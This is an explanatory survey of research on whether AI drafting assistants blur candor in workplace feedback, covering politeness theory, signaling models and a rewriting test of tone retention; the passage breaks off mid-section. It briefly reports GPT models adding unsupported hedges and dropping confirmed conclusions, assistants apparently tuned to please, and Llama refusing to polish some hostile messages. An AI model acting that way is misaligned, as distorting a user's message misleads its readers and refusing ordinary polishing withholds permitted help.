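# How AI drafting assistants change candor in workplace feedback and dissent

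## What candor is, and how people soften criticism without AI

AI drafting assistants write, complete or rewrite messages that people then send as their own. Many office workers now use them for emails, performance reviews and comments on each other's work. Much of that writing is criticism, such as pointing out that a colleague's figures are wrong, a plan will not work or a manager has misread a contract. Organizations rely on such criticism to find and fix their mistakes. Researchers in communication, management, economics and computer science have begun to ask whether AI help makes it more polite and hedged, whether readers learn less from it, and whether mistakes last longer as a result.

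Suppose someone finds an error in a budget that her colleague is about to send to a client. She could write: "The total is wrong. You counted the March refunds twice, so it's about $40,000 too high. Don't send this." Or she could paste that note into a drafting assistant, ask for a friendlier version, and send the result: "Thanks so much for pulling this together! It's in great shape. Before we share it, it might be worth taking another look at the refund figures."

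Her colleague learns from the blunt note where the error is, how large it is, that she is sure of it, and that the budget must not go out. If he gets the friendlier note instead, he learns only that the refunds deserve a look. He might find the double count in five minutes, or he might glance down the refund column, notice nothing odd and send the budget, because he can't know that she has already checked.

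She could have been polite without that loss by writing, "Thanks for pulling this together. The March refunds are in there twice, so the total is about $40,000 too high. That has to be fixed before it goes out." This version keeps the thanks and includes every fact from the blunt one.

### Candor, politeness and information

Candor means letting the recipient learn what the sender really thinks, including how serious the sender thinks a problem is. Directness is the narrower practice of stating the point instead of leaving the recipient to work it out. Politeness is wording that protects the recipient's or the sender's standing. Hedging is wording, such as "might" or "perhaps", that lowers the stated certainty or force of a claim. Informativeness is how much a reader can correctly infer from a message about the problem and the sender's judgment of it.

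People often treat these as one scale that runs from blunt to nice. A few one-line messages about the same budget show that they vary separately:

- "Sorry, I know you were up late with this, but the March refunds are in twice." This is polite, direct and exact.
- "Honestly, this is sloppy." This is rude and direct, and the recipient has no idea what to fix. The sender has been candid about her opinion and has given almost no information about the problem.
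- "I only checked March, so there may be other double counts." The hedge adds information here, because it marks the real limit of what the sender knows.
- "The refunds might be a touch high." If the sender is certain of the error, the hedge misleads.
- "Did the March refunds come through on both sheets?" This is indirect, yet a colleague who knows the spreadsheet will probably get the point at once. A new hire may just answer the question.

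Hedges are the hardest of these to interpret. A writer may use "might" because she is unsure, or because she is sure but wants to be gentle. The reader has to guess which from what he knows about her, the subject and how people in that office usually write.

Much workplace criticism also travels upward, and management researchers study it as "voice" and "silence." Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, defined upward voice as volunteering suggestions, concerns, information about problems or opinions about work to someone in a higher position. Silence is withholding them, which deprives the organization of the input. In a 2022 follow-up review, Morrison kept the definition narrow. Voice must be informal, discretionary and intended to improve something, and it excludes talk that stays among peers and whistleblowing to outsiders. An employee can meet this definition with very little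 candor. If the colleague with the budget were her boss, "it might be worth taking another look" would count as voice, but the boss would still not know that $40,000 was at stake.

### What drafting assistants do

Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020) gave the field its name and usual definition. The term refers to communication between people in which software changes, extends or writes messages on one person's behalf to serve that person's goals. It covers everything from autocorrect to fully machine-written messages, but excludes news-feed ranking algorithms and conversations with a chatbot that represents nobody.

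Gmail's Smart Reply, an early tool, offers three short answers to an incoming email. Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020) gives "Sounds good!", "See you then!" and "Tuesday works for me!" as examples of replies to a proposed meeting time. Hancock and colleagues cite a study that found smart replies in text messaging overly positive, and they suggest the tone might spread to people who never used the feature. They also mention a 2018 product that coached people on the right tone for an email to the boss.

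Assistants built on large language models do much more. They can turn a few rough notes into a full performance review, or make a message the sender has already written warmer, shorter or more professional. The second use, polishing, matters most for candor because a blunter original exists and someone can compare the two versions.

Three of the dimensions that Hancock and colleagues use to sort these systems matter for criticism. Magnitude is how much of the message the AI changes, from a corrected spelling to a whole new text. Autonomy is how much the AI does without the sender's supervision. The optimization goal is what the changes are for, such as making the sender appear likable, trustworthy or dominant. A tool optimized for likability could have the opposite effect on the budget note from one optimized for clarity, so "AI help" has no single expected effect.

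Senders often do not disclose the help, and recipients presumably take the words as the sender's own. That assumption may be weakening. In *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) asked a representative sample of 765 Americans about AI tools that alter text, voice or video. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents rated others' likelihood of using such tools at 71 and their own at 40.

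### Why people soften criticism

The standard account of how people soften criticism comes from Brown and Levinson (1978). *Universals in language usage* compared polite speech in three unrelated languages (Tamil, the Mayan language Tzeltal, and English) and built a general model from the parallels. The model centers on face, a person's public standing. People want others to approve of them and not to impose on them. A correction at work usually threatens both wishes, because criticism threatens the wish for approval and an instruction to redo the work threatens the wish to be left alone.

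A teaching page from Hong Kong Polytechnic University sets out, in order, the choices facing a speaker with something threatening to say. The speaker first decides whether to say it at all, and then whether to state it openly or only hint at it. Brown and Levinson call a hint "off record", and people use hints because they can deny them later. Someone who remarks that March looks like a surprisingly good month for refunds can insist that she was only making conversation. A speaker who states the point openly can do so baldly ("the refunds are in twice") or soften it. Softening may appeal to the listener's wish for approval, through praise and talk of "we", or to the wish for freedom, through apologies, questions and hedges.

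In this model, how much a speaker softens a remark depends on the social distance between the two people, the hearer's power over the speaker, and how serious an imposition their culture considers the remark to be. The model predicts more softening toward a director than toward a friend at work. It also allows for bluntness that doesn't offend. People stop softening when a matter is urgent or a warning plainly serves the hearer, for example when a colleague is about to email the wrong client.

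Other scholars have disputed the original proposal that the model holds in every culture. The evidence on drafting assistants requires only the weaker claim that people in ordinary offices routinely soften criticism for reasons they would defend, which is hard to doubt. The theory cannot provide an estimate of how much people soften criticism or how much of that softening readers can undo.

### Measuring the kindness bias

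Benoît, Perry and Reuben (2026), in *Performance-Feedback*, measured both. They ran their online experiment with British participants in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, which let them rule out AI help with the writing.

The 847 writers had 15 minutes to write a short essay about a picture. Each then guessed the average grade, from 1 to 5, that ten evaluators would give it. The 1,560 evaluators graded ten essays each and earned a 50-pence bonus whenever their grade matched the most common grade from the essay's other nine evaluators. After grading, each evaluator wrote at least 50 words about one of the essays, picked at random. Of the evaluators, 1,437 addressed their feedback to the writer and were told not to mention the grade. The other 123 explained their grade knowing that the writer would never see the explanation. Writers in the feedback groups later returned to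 read one evaluator's comment, and most then guessed their average grade again.

Two evaluators commented on essays that both received a 3. One, whose comment would be shared with the writer, began with "I think this was a good attempt", called the flow "a bit muddled at times" and ended "All in all, it was enjoyable!" The other, writing in confidence, found that the story "lacked something" and that the grammar was "pretty poor". The researchers had a language model, GPT-3.5, rate the tone of every comment from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive), and it gave the shared comment 0.2 and the confidential one −0.6. Because the essays and evaluators were different, this pair is only an illustration, but the averages show the same pattern. For essays graded 1 or 2, confidential comments averaged about −0.4 and shared comments about 0.0. Shared comments on an essay graded 2 read about as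 favorably as confidential comments on an essay graded 3. For essays graded 4 or 5 the gap disappeared, presumably because there was little to soften.

The kindness bias is the tendency to write more favorable feedback when its subject will read it than when it is confidential. The bias is largest for the worst work. In the regressions by Benoît and colleagues, comments on an essay one standard deviation better were 0.93 standard deviations more positive when they were confidential and 0.60 when the writer would read them. Tone therefore rose about a third less with quality in shared feedback, so comments on bad and good essays sounded more alike.

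The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. Only 123 people wrote confidential comments, and their task differed slightly because they were justifying a grade, while everyone else was telling a person how well he or she had done. Part of the gap may come from that difference rather than from kindness.

The feedback's warm tone misled the writers little, if at all. Those who had expected a middling grade lowered their estimate after reading feedback from an evaluator who had given them a 1 or a 2, even though that feedback was as warm as a confidential comment on a middling essay. Overall, writers moved their guess about 0.45 points toward the evaluator's unseen grade for every point by which the two had first differed.

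Moving the full point would have been a mistake, since the comment reflected one opinion out of ten. The researchers' model of belief makes this precise. Let z be the grade a writer expects at first, let N be the confidence behind that guess, counted in evaluators' grades, and let k be the grade the writer reads into the comment. Their formula simplifies so that the expected average should move by

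(k − z) × (N + 10) / (10 × (N + 1)).

A writer moves at least a tenth of the way, however confident they are in the first guess, because this evaluator's grade makes up a tenth of the average. A writer with no confidence in that guess (N near 0) moves the whole way.

In the February 2026 version of the paper, Benoît and colleagues compared how far writers moved with the movement that would have best matched the final grades. Writers moved by 0.46 points per point of difference, and 0.53 would have been ideal. In terms of the formula, they gave their own first guess the weight of about one and a half evaluators' grades when it deserved the weight of about one. They underreacted modestly, but after the researchers controlled for characteristics of the writers and essays, the gap shrank to 0.45 against 0.49 and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers never asked writers what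 grade they thought lay behind the comment, so a writer who missed some of the criticism would look the same in these data as one who understood it perfectly but gave one stranger's view little weight.

The experiment also suggests that encouragement can affect what people do after they have taken in the information. In one part, 377 writers chose between a bonus that depended on ranking in the top three of ten and a lottery with a 30% chance of the same money. Among writers with the same updated estimate of their grade, those who had received warmer feedback were more likely to bet on their own essay, by about 11 percentage points for each standard deviation of warmth. This is only an association, because nobody assigned the warmth at random.

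Writers who revised their work improved it more when the feedback was more concrete. Another 188 writers could spend five minutes revising their essay with the feedback in front of them, and 37% did. Neither the tone of the feedback nor its concreteness predicted who would revise. New evaluators gave the revised essays 0.18 points more on average than the originals had received, and among writers who revised, feedback that was one standard deviation more concrete was associated with a further gain of 0.11 points. In the August 2026 version of the paper, that extra gain appears mainly among women. In the February version, which used a different measure of concreteness, it did not differ by sex, so the evidence for a sex difference is weak. The study also had no group that revised without feedback, so it can't show how much of the 0.18-point gain came from the extra five minutes of work alone.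 Concreteness and kindness are separate properties of a comment, so a drafting assistant could in principle add warmth without removing any specifics.

The experiment leaves out much of office life. The participants were strangers who exchanged one written comment and never dealt with each other again, and no evaluator had to worry that a writer could affect her career. Colleagues who know each other's habits might interpret softened criticism better than these writers did, but they also have stronger reasons to soften it. Evaluators also couldn't stay silent, because the task required a comment. In a separate experiment by the economists Coutts, Koh and Murad, a quarter of managers withheld feedback, some of it positive, according to a University of Portsmouth summary.

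AI-polished criticism should therefore be compared with what the person would have said without AI, if anything. The woman who found the budget error would probably not have sent "The total is wrong" to a colleague she has to work with next week, let alone to her boss. She would have softened it herself or said nothing. We learn little from finding that an assistant's version is gentler than a blunt original unless we also know how gentle her own version would have been and what her colleague would have made of it. The writers in 2022 could partly see past kind wording to the criticism because they had spent their lives reading other people's kind wording. That experiment was run before ChatGPT, so it could not show whether the skill carries over to text softened by a machine.

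## Three predictions: AI drafting hides criticism, releases it, or makes no lasting difference

Readers of softened criticism have always had to adjust for the writer's kindness. When an AI assistant has reworked the message, they also have to adjust for how the software tends to change wording, usually without knowing that the writer used it. Serious theory supports each of three predictions about the result.

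The pessimistic prediction is that AI drafting hides criticism, because the assistant removes the wording that showed how bad a problem was, and polished wording is no longer a sign that the writer took care. The optimistic prediction is that people who would have kept quiet, because they feared giving offense or couldn't find the words, send their criticism after all. The third prediction is that readers adapt by learning what the new style means and discounting it, much as the writers studied by Benoît and colleagues discounted human kindness, and workplaces are soon about as candid as they were before.

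More than one of these predictions could hold at once. People in an office might write more criticism but state less of it clearly, while their readers slowly get better at interpreting it.

### Loss: polished criticism tells readers less

Kindness can blur a judgment as well as soften it, and the model of polite speech by Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, shows how. In their running example, Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how it was. Ann privately thinks it deserves s hearts, from zero to three. Each remark w that she could make has a score:

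ω_inf × ln P(s | w) + ω_soc × E[V | w] + ω_pres × ln P(φ | w) − C(w)

Ann is more likely to choose a remark with a higher score. The first term measures informativeness, or how likely Bob is to guess her real opinion from the remark. The second measures kindness, as the number of hearts Bob will think he earned, on average. The third measures how well the remark conveys φ, the mix of honesty and kindness she hopes Bob will see in her. C is a small penalty for longer remarks. The three ω's are weights that add up to one.

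Ann's real opinion, s, doesn't appear in the kindness term. If she cared only about kindness, she would call every poem "amazing", and Bob would learn nothing from her remarks even if he knew exactly how kind she was. As the weight on kindness grows, her remarks about good and bad poems become more alike.

People don't go that far. Yoon and colleagues had 202 Americans choose what Ann would say from eight remarks ("terrible," "bad," "good," "amazing" and the negation of each). When Ann wanted to be both informative and kind about Bob's bad poem, participants favored indirect remarks such as "it wasn't terrible." When she wanted only to make Bob feel good, the best-fitting weight on informing him was still 0.25. A model with all three goals explained the choices at least 50,000 times better than any version with fewer. However, *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*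 (2025) makes the fair objection that models of this kind explain choices among a few fixed phrases rather than open writing.

A drafting assistant may soften or sharpen feedback more than a person would. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave similar scenarios to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and estimated the same weights. Instructions to be kind or to be informative moved the models in the expected direction, and by more than the same goals had moved people. Asking an assistant to "make this nicer" might therefore soften a draft more than the writer would have, and "make this clearer" might push it just as far the other way. The models tested are now more than a year old, but the balance probably still depends on the request.

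An assistant can also weaken a message when nobody has asked it to be kind. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) reports that when GPT models revised academic papers to hold up under review, they added qualifications that the writers' material didn't support and sometimes dropped conclusions the writers had confirmed.

The other half of the case for loss concerns effort. In the theory of costly signaling, which the economist Michael Spence introduced in 1973, a signal is credible when it is harder to send for people who lack the quality it is supposed to show. Two careful paragraphs about a colleague's plan used to take perhaps an hour to write, and now anyone can produce them with AI in ten seconds. Someone with only a vague dislike of the plan wouldn't have spent the hour, so the paragraphs used to show the writer's conviction as well as their opinion.

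### Measured evidence from job applications

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured this kind of loss in job applications on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the site introduced a button that writes the proposal for the applicant. Employers can't see who used it.

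The researchers had a language model grade how well each proposal fitted its job, using nine criteria for a total score from 0 to 18. Five of the criteria, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job post, concerned tailoring and counted double. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same person got no credit for tailoring. The researchers measured effort as the time from an applicant's first click on the job post to submission. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half.

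Before ChatGPT, a well-tailored proposal was a sign of effort and of good work to come. Proposals scored higher when applicants spent longer on them, even among proposals by the same person. Among applicants who were hired, each extra point was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. Employers also valued tailoring. A score one standard deviation higher raised an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67.

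By the spring of 2024 that figure had fallen to $14.85, and the score no longer predicted five-star work. Among applicants who wrote proposals with the site's tool, those who spent less time had higher scores, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Time spent still predicted good work about as well as before, but employers could no longer infer from the text how much time an applicant had spent.

The proposals' scores were more spread out after ChatGPT than before, with a standard deviation of 4.63 instead of 2.96. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference was no longer very informative. A study that only checks whether AI makes everyone's writing look the same would miss this loss of information.

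Galdin and Silbert also simulated the pre-ChatGPT market with no informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures estimate the effect of losing the signal entirely with everything else held fixed, but in the real market the signal kept some of its value to employers. The before-and-after comparison reflects that partial loss, but it also includes the effects of other changes in the market during those years.

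How much of this applies to criticism at work depends on whether readers rely on the effort behind it or on facts they can check. Nearly all the applicants were strangers to the employer, and a proposal written in two minutes contains few facts that an employer can check. A criticism such as "The March refunds are in twice" is just as true and checkable if it took no effort to write. The evidence is therefore strongest for criticism that readers take seriously because of the effort behind it, such as a long objection to a strategy that nobody can yet prove wrong.

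### Release: more people speak up

The argument that AI drafting releases criticism starts with the people who say nothing. *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) explains why a hint can be worth making when a plain statement is not. Its main example is a driver who wants to bribe a police officer but doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. An honest officer would arrest the driver for an open offer. If the driver instead makes a vague remark about taking care of the ticket on the spot, a corrupt officer will recognize the offer, while an honest one can't prove anything and just writes the ticket.

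An employee who finds a mistake in her boss's budget has a similar problem, since she may not know whether the boss is receptive or defensive. Suppose there is a 30% chance that he is defensive. If the mistake goes out, it costs her 10 points of trouble. If he fixes it, she suffers an awkward minute, worth 2 points. If she bluntly corrects a defensive boss, she pays 50. Her expected costs are:

- Silence: 10.
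- A blunt correction: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 50 = 16.4.
- A hint that a receptive boss understands and a defensive one ignores: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4.

If her only choices are bluntness and silence, she stays silent. Given the harms assumed here, she would do so whenever the chance that her boss would be defensive was above one in six. Once she can give a good hint, she does, and the mistake gets fixed 70% of the time instead of never.

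In this invented example, a drafting assistant has to find wording direct enough for the receptive boss to notice and mild enough for the defensive one to let pass. If it softens the message so much that the receptive boss misses it too, the writer's loss goes back to 10 and she might as well have said nothing. If she could have written a good hint herself, the assistant adds little. The gains should therefore go mostly to people who struggle with wording, such as new hires and those writing in a second language. Hiring offers a parallel. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) cites a study in which an older, non-generative writing aid led employers to hire more of the applicants who used it, with no evidence that the employers were less satisfied afterwards.

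Lee and Pinker, in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, extend the theory from bribes and threats to everyday conversation, which is closer to office life and where the penalties are emotional rather than legal. Yoon and colleagues doubt that deniability explains most politeness, because people are polite even to friends they have no conflict with. On their account, someone may keep quiet simply because she can't find a remark that is both honest and kind, and an assistant could help with that too.

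A more serious objection is that better wording can't do much for people who fear the reaction to the message itself. A director who has staked his reputation on a product launch may punish whoever tells him it will fail, even if the email is tactful.

Hints are also hard to pass on. Pinker and colleagues point out that people outside a conversation can understand a plain statement and repeat it accurately, whereas a hint makes sense only in its context. The boss may understand "another look at the refund figures", but if he forwards it to an accountant who wasn't at the meeting, the accountant may not. Criticism that AI brings out as hints could therefore help the first reader but fail the organization when someone else has to act on it.

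### Adaptation: readers learn to discount

Game theorists call messages "cheap talk" if they take no money or effort to send and nobody can enforce them. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, cheap talk can reveal everything the sender knows if the sender and the reader want exactly the same thing, but reveals nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed. Most criticism at work falls in between, because the critic wants the colleague to fix the problem but also wants to spare his feelings.

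Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that when the sender's and receiver's interests only partly align, the sender ends up reporting only which broad category the truth falls in. For example, suppose the severity of a problem is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the critic would like her colleague to think it 0.1 milder than it is. Exact reports can't last, because if he took them at face value, she would understate each one by 0.1, he would learn to add 0.1 back, and she would then understate by more.

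Two broad categories can last. She writes "a small issue" for anything below 0.7 and "a real problem" for anything above it. He takes the phrases to mean about 0.35 and 0.85, the middle of each range. At 0.7 she would like him to believe 0.6, which is equally far from both, so she has no reason to move the boundary. If she wanted to understate the problem by only 0.05, three categories could last. If she wanted to understate it by 0.25 or more, he would learn nothing from her words. People therefore blur some differences on purpose, even without software.

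In this model the choice of words doesn't matter. If "a real problem" became "a wonderful opportunity to refine the numbers," the colleague would learn just as much, as long as everyone knew what the new phrase meant. The model also assumes that writing takes no effort, so an assistant that makes it easier changes nothing. This is the strongest argument for adaptation. It fails if the assistant changes which problems get the same wording, for example because its makers tuned it to please and it behaves like a critic who wants to shade by 0.2.

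Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) showed in *Noisy talk* that a small amount of random garbling can improve communication in this kind of model, for almost any size of conflict between the two sides. But an assistant softens messages in a pattern, not at random, so the result is at most a reason not to assume that vaguer messages are always worse.

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added deterrents to misstating the truth, such as the time it takes to falsify numbers, the risk of discovery or plain discomfort. Senders then exaggerate, and readers correctly allow for it. But if managers call decent work "excellent" and the scale goes no higher, excellent work gets the same label. The weaker the deterrents, the more cases share that top label. An AI assistant may well weaken them by sparing a manager the work of composing three warm paragraphs about a mediocre employee.

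*LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) distinguishes a shift from a collapse, and Kartik's senders produce both. A shift changes all messages in a predictable way, so a reader who knows about it can undo it, while a collapse turns different judgments into nearly the same text, which no reader can undo. The paper tests for the difference by training a new reader, in this case a computer model, on polished messages and measuring how much of the lost signal it recovers, and for hostile comments most of the signal was not recovered.

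Even a shift takes some learning, and people learn unevenly. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments on cheap talk, in which senders tend to reveal more than theory predicts, while receivers sometimes trust biased messages too much and sometimes discount them too heavily.

Readers can also adjust to a new style without recovering the information it hides. Employers on Freelancer.com adjusted fairly quickly. Before ChatGPT, a proposal three points better raised an applicant's chances by 30 to 40%, but the boost fell to about 10% after the site introduced its AI drafting tool. Employers had sensibly learned to pay less attention to proposals, but this didn't help them find the good applicants.

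Readers can turn to other evidence instead. According to Vaccari's summary, Cui, Dias and Ye found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) that employers relied more on work histories. In Vaccari's model, able applicants can still prove themselves after AI has made imitation easier, but they may have to produce much more or do something harder to fake, such as a supervised trial. Similarly, an office critic could attach the two bank statements that show the double count.

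### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much information a collapse could lose and how much release would make up for the loss. A reviewer reads a colleague's plan and decides that its main problem is minor, serious or urgent, each with probability one third. Learning which judgment the reviewer holds provides log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

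If softened feedback keeps a different wording for each of the three levels of severity, however gentle, an informed reader recovers all 1.58 bits. If polishing gives "serious" and "urgent" problems the same wording, the reader can still identify minor problems, which make up a third of cases. In the other two thirds, the reader can't tell which of two equally likely levels is meant, which is one bit of uncertainty. On average, the reader loses 0.67 bits, or 42%, and recovers 0.92.

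If more reviewers spoke up, they could make up for the information lost from each message. Assuming the reader learns nothing from silence, the information that gets through is the share of reviewers who speak up multiplied by the bits in each message. To offset a drop from 1.58 to 0.92 bits per message, that share would have to grow by a factor of about 1.7. An office where 30% of reviewers speak up would need 52% to do so. An office where 60% already do couldn't fully make up the loss, because it would need more than 100%.

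These figures depend on several assumptions that real offices break.

**Readers know what the wording means.** Suppose the assistant softens wording by one step: urgent problems get the wording people used for serious ones, serious problems get the wording for minor ones, and minor problems get pure praise. If everyone uses it, readers can learn the new meanings and lose no information. If half the reviewers use it and readers can't tell which half, the old "minor" wording is equally likely to mean minor or serious, and the old "serious" wording is equally likely to mean serious or urgent. Those two wordings make up two thirds of all messages, so only 0.92 bits of information get through, the same as in the collapse.

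The figure of 1.7 times is based on the assumption that silence tells the manager nothing. Often a manager who hears nothing can't tell whether the reviewer was frightened, was satisfied or never opened the file. But a manager who knows that the reviewer has read the plan, and that she goes quiet when the news is bad, can learn something from her silence. Speaking up then adds less, so the required increase is larger than 1.7 times. On the other hand, if the silent reviewers had the worst news, their messages may be worth more than average when they do send them.

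**The calculation assumes that the three judgments are equally likely.** If instead 70% of problems are minor, 25% serious and 5% urgent, the same collapse loses only 18% of the information, and a 1.2-fold increase in speaking up offsets the loss.

The 18% figure counts all bits equally, but it includes every urgent warning, which may be the part the office most needs. If the colleague would drop everything for a serious problem too, merging serious and urgent problems makes no practical difference. If only an urgent problem justifies canceling tomorrow's launch, he can either treat every message that could mean either as urgent and accept false alarms, or risk missing a disaster.

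Crawford and Sobel's model suggests that many reviewers don't keep all three judgments distinct even when they write without AI. If a reviewer would have used the same gentle phrase for both serious and urgent problems anyway, polishing removes no information, and an assistant that asked her how bad the problem was could add some.

### What each prediction says we should observe

The three predictions differ on what happens to the wording of criticism, readers' understanding of it, and the amount people send. A count of critical messages can't show which prediction is right, because the number could double while each message became useless. Comparing texts before and after polishing isn't enough either, because it leaves out the people who would otherwise have sent nothing.

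| Prediction | Wording | Readers | Criticism and mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Mild and severe criticisms come out nearly alike, or careful wording stops predicting effort and conviction | Misjudge severity even after long practice with polished text | Any increase in speaking up is too small to compensate, and mistakes last longer |
| Release | Messages are kinder but still specific enough to act on | Understand the problem and take less offense | More people raise problems they would have kept to themselves, especially those who struggle with wording, and organizations catch mistakes sooner |
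| Adaptation | The style changes, but different judgments still get different wording | Misjudge severity at first and then improve, faster where they know who uses AI | The amount of criticism changes little, and any early rise in missed mistakes fades |

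## Rewriting tests of tone: which signals survive when a model polishes a message

Researchers can test the prediction that polishing removes signals of tone without observing an office. They take messages whose tone people have already rated, have a model polish them, and measure how well a reader can still infer the original ratings from the polished versions. The results can show whether polishing only shifts the tone of messages or makes messages with different tones sound the same.

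### How the MEZZO test works

Chen and Chen built a detailed test of this kind, called MEZZO. It uses 33,841 short English messages from seven public datasets of tweets, online comments, requests and reactions to news stories. People had already rated these messages for six social signals: toxicity, politeness, emotion intensity, irony, empathy and distress. Two further sets that people had sorted by topic and by sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) served as controls, because polishing should not change a message's topic or sentiment.

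Four models polished the messages: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Anyone can download and run these models, which are small by current standards at 7 to 14 billion parameters. The main request was one an office worker might type: "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." Three of the models also received separate requests to correct only the grammar, spelling and punctuation, to make the message sound more professional, and to polish it while keeping the writer's tone and emotional intensity.

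Any rewording might confuse a reader a little. To check for this, Chen and Chen also used ordinary translation software to translate every message into German and back, which changes many of the words but isn't meant to improve the writing.

The readers in the test were models too. For each signal, Chen and Chen trained a language model called RoBERTa-large to predict the human ratings from the original messages. They then gave it the polished versions and calculated

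retention = corr(reading of polished message, human rating) / corr(reading of original message, human rating).

The rank correlation is 1 if the reader model puts the messages in the same order as the human raters did, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Irony, topic and sentiment are categories, so they use a measure of classification accuracy instead. The reader model's toxicity estimates had a correlation of 0.830 with the human ratings on the original comments and 0.345 after Llama had polished them, so retention was 0.345 / 0.830, or 42%.

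### How much of each signal survived

This is what the reader model could still recover after the plain request to polish:

| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 10% | 13% | 25% | 36% | 21% |
| Toxicity | 94% | 90% | 76% | 42% | 92% |
| Politeness | 97% | 95% | 90% | 67% | 89% |
| Distress | 101% | 98% | 98% | 86% | 98% |
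| Emotion intensity | 98% | 99% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Empathy | 105% | 107% | 108% | 95% | 100% |
| Irony | 101% | 101% | 100% | 101% | 97% |
| Sentiment | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Topic | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

(A figure above 100% means that the reader model did slightly better on the polished text.)

Most signals survived nearly intact. Toxicity and politeness were preserved least, and the loss depended heavily on the model. Llama rewrote more than three times as much of each message as Qwen3-14B did, and it produced the study's most striking results. Testing only Qwen3-14B with this request would have suggested that polishing is almost harmless.

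Chen and Chen then compared losses with the amount of rewriting across fourteen conditions, which covered the different models and requests as well as back-translation. On average, for each additional 10% of words changed, retention fell by 9.7 points for toxicity, 7.8 for politeness, 2.5 for emotion intensity, 2.1 for distress, and less than one for irony, empathy, topic and sentiment.

Qwen2.5-7B and back-translation changed similar shares of the words (25% and 21%), but the model lost 24 points of the toxicity signal and back-translation only 8. The toxicity loss therefore depends on which words change, not just how many. For politeness, the two scored about the same (90% and 89%), so some of that loss may come from rewording of any kind.

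With Llama, polishing reduced differences in toxicity most among the more hostile comments. A one-point gap in the reader model's toxicity ratings shrank to about 0.59 points among the milder comments and to only 0.06 among the more hostile ones. Politeness followed a weaker version of the same pattern, with the rudest fifth of requests gaining about three times as much apparent politeness as the most polite fifth. Apparent distress, by contrast, rose at every level, but it rose most in the calm messages, so the differences between messages shrank.

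In one case, Llama changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which kept the prediction but removed the contempt. In an example pair from the study, the reader model scored a mildly dismissive comment at 0.33 for toxicity and an openly hostile one at 0.93. After polishing, they scored 0.04 and 0.01, so the hostile comment now seemed the milder of the two.

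### The words that disappear

The losses come largely from a few kinds of expression that style guides tell writers to avoid. Llama removed repeated punctuation from 84% of the messages that contained it, profanity from 82%, exclamation marks from 71%, intensifiers such as "very" from 65%, and stretched-out words such as "sooo" from 55%. It removed first-person pronouns from only 5%. Qwen3-14B made such cuts much less often, removing profanity from 26% of the messages that contained it and exclamation marks from 8%.

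A person reading the original comments would use features such as profanity and exclamation marks to judge how angry the writer was. The presence of profanity alone correlated at 0.46 with the human toxicity ratings. But a careless writer and a furious one may both type three exclamation marks, and a model polishing the message can't distinguish the two writers from the text alone.

Llama also refused to rewrite 7.5% of the toxicity comments, nearly all of them very hostile. Chen and Chen left these comments out of the 42% retention figure, which would have been 31% if they had counted each refusal as the message the recipient got. But in an office, the writer would see the refusal and could still send the original or tone it down by hand.

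### Whether readers can adjust

To find out how much of the loss was only a shift, Chen and Chen trained a new reader model on polished messages. For toxicity after Llama's polishing, its correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.345 to 0.533, against 0.830 on the originals. The new reader had recovered

(0.533 − 0.345) / (0.830 − 0.345) = 39% of the loss.

For politeness, it recovered 54%. For emotion intensity and distress, where there was less to recover, retraining didn't help.

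They also tried warning the reader. They told Qwen3-14B, this time acting as the reader, that an AI assistant had polished the message, and told it to judge what the original writer felt. The warning recovered only 6% of the toxicity loss, compared with 78% of the much smaller loss from back-translation. This suggests that a label such as "written with AI" may not be enough for readers to correct for the softening.

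Another reader might recover more than 39%. Chen and Chen trained the new reader once, on at most 4,000 messages, and a more capable reader might pick up traces that it missed. A colleague could also use what she knows about the sender, or ask him how serious the matter is. But the retrained reader had an advantage that few people at work have, because it saw only polished messages, all from the same model. Someone reading an ordinary inbox has to guess which messages AI has polished.

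The study tested the effect of that guess by simulating a company that sorts incoming complaints by how hostile they sound and deals with the top tenth first. Half of the senders polished their complaints with Llama. Among the most hostile senders, the reader model placed 73% of those who wrote unaided in the top tenth, but only 6% of those who polished.

The company might not notice the effect of polishing. Chen and Chen scored the ranking of senders from 0 to 1 by how well it put the most hostile ones at the top. The score was 0.89 when nobody polished and 0.85 when half did, because the unpolished hostile messages still rose to the top. It fell to 0.68 only when everyone polished. The people who use the tool therefore lose out, at least if the company sorts complaints by tone. If it sorts them by what happened, an employee who calmly reports a blocked fire exit should lose nothing.

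### How much the request matters

The same model can do very different amounts of damage depending on what the writer asks for:

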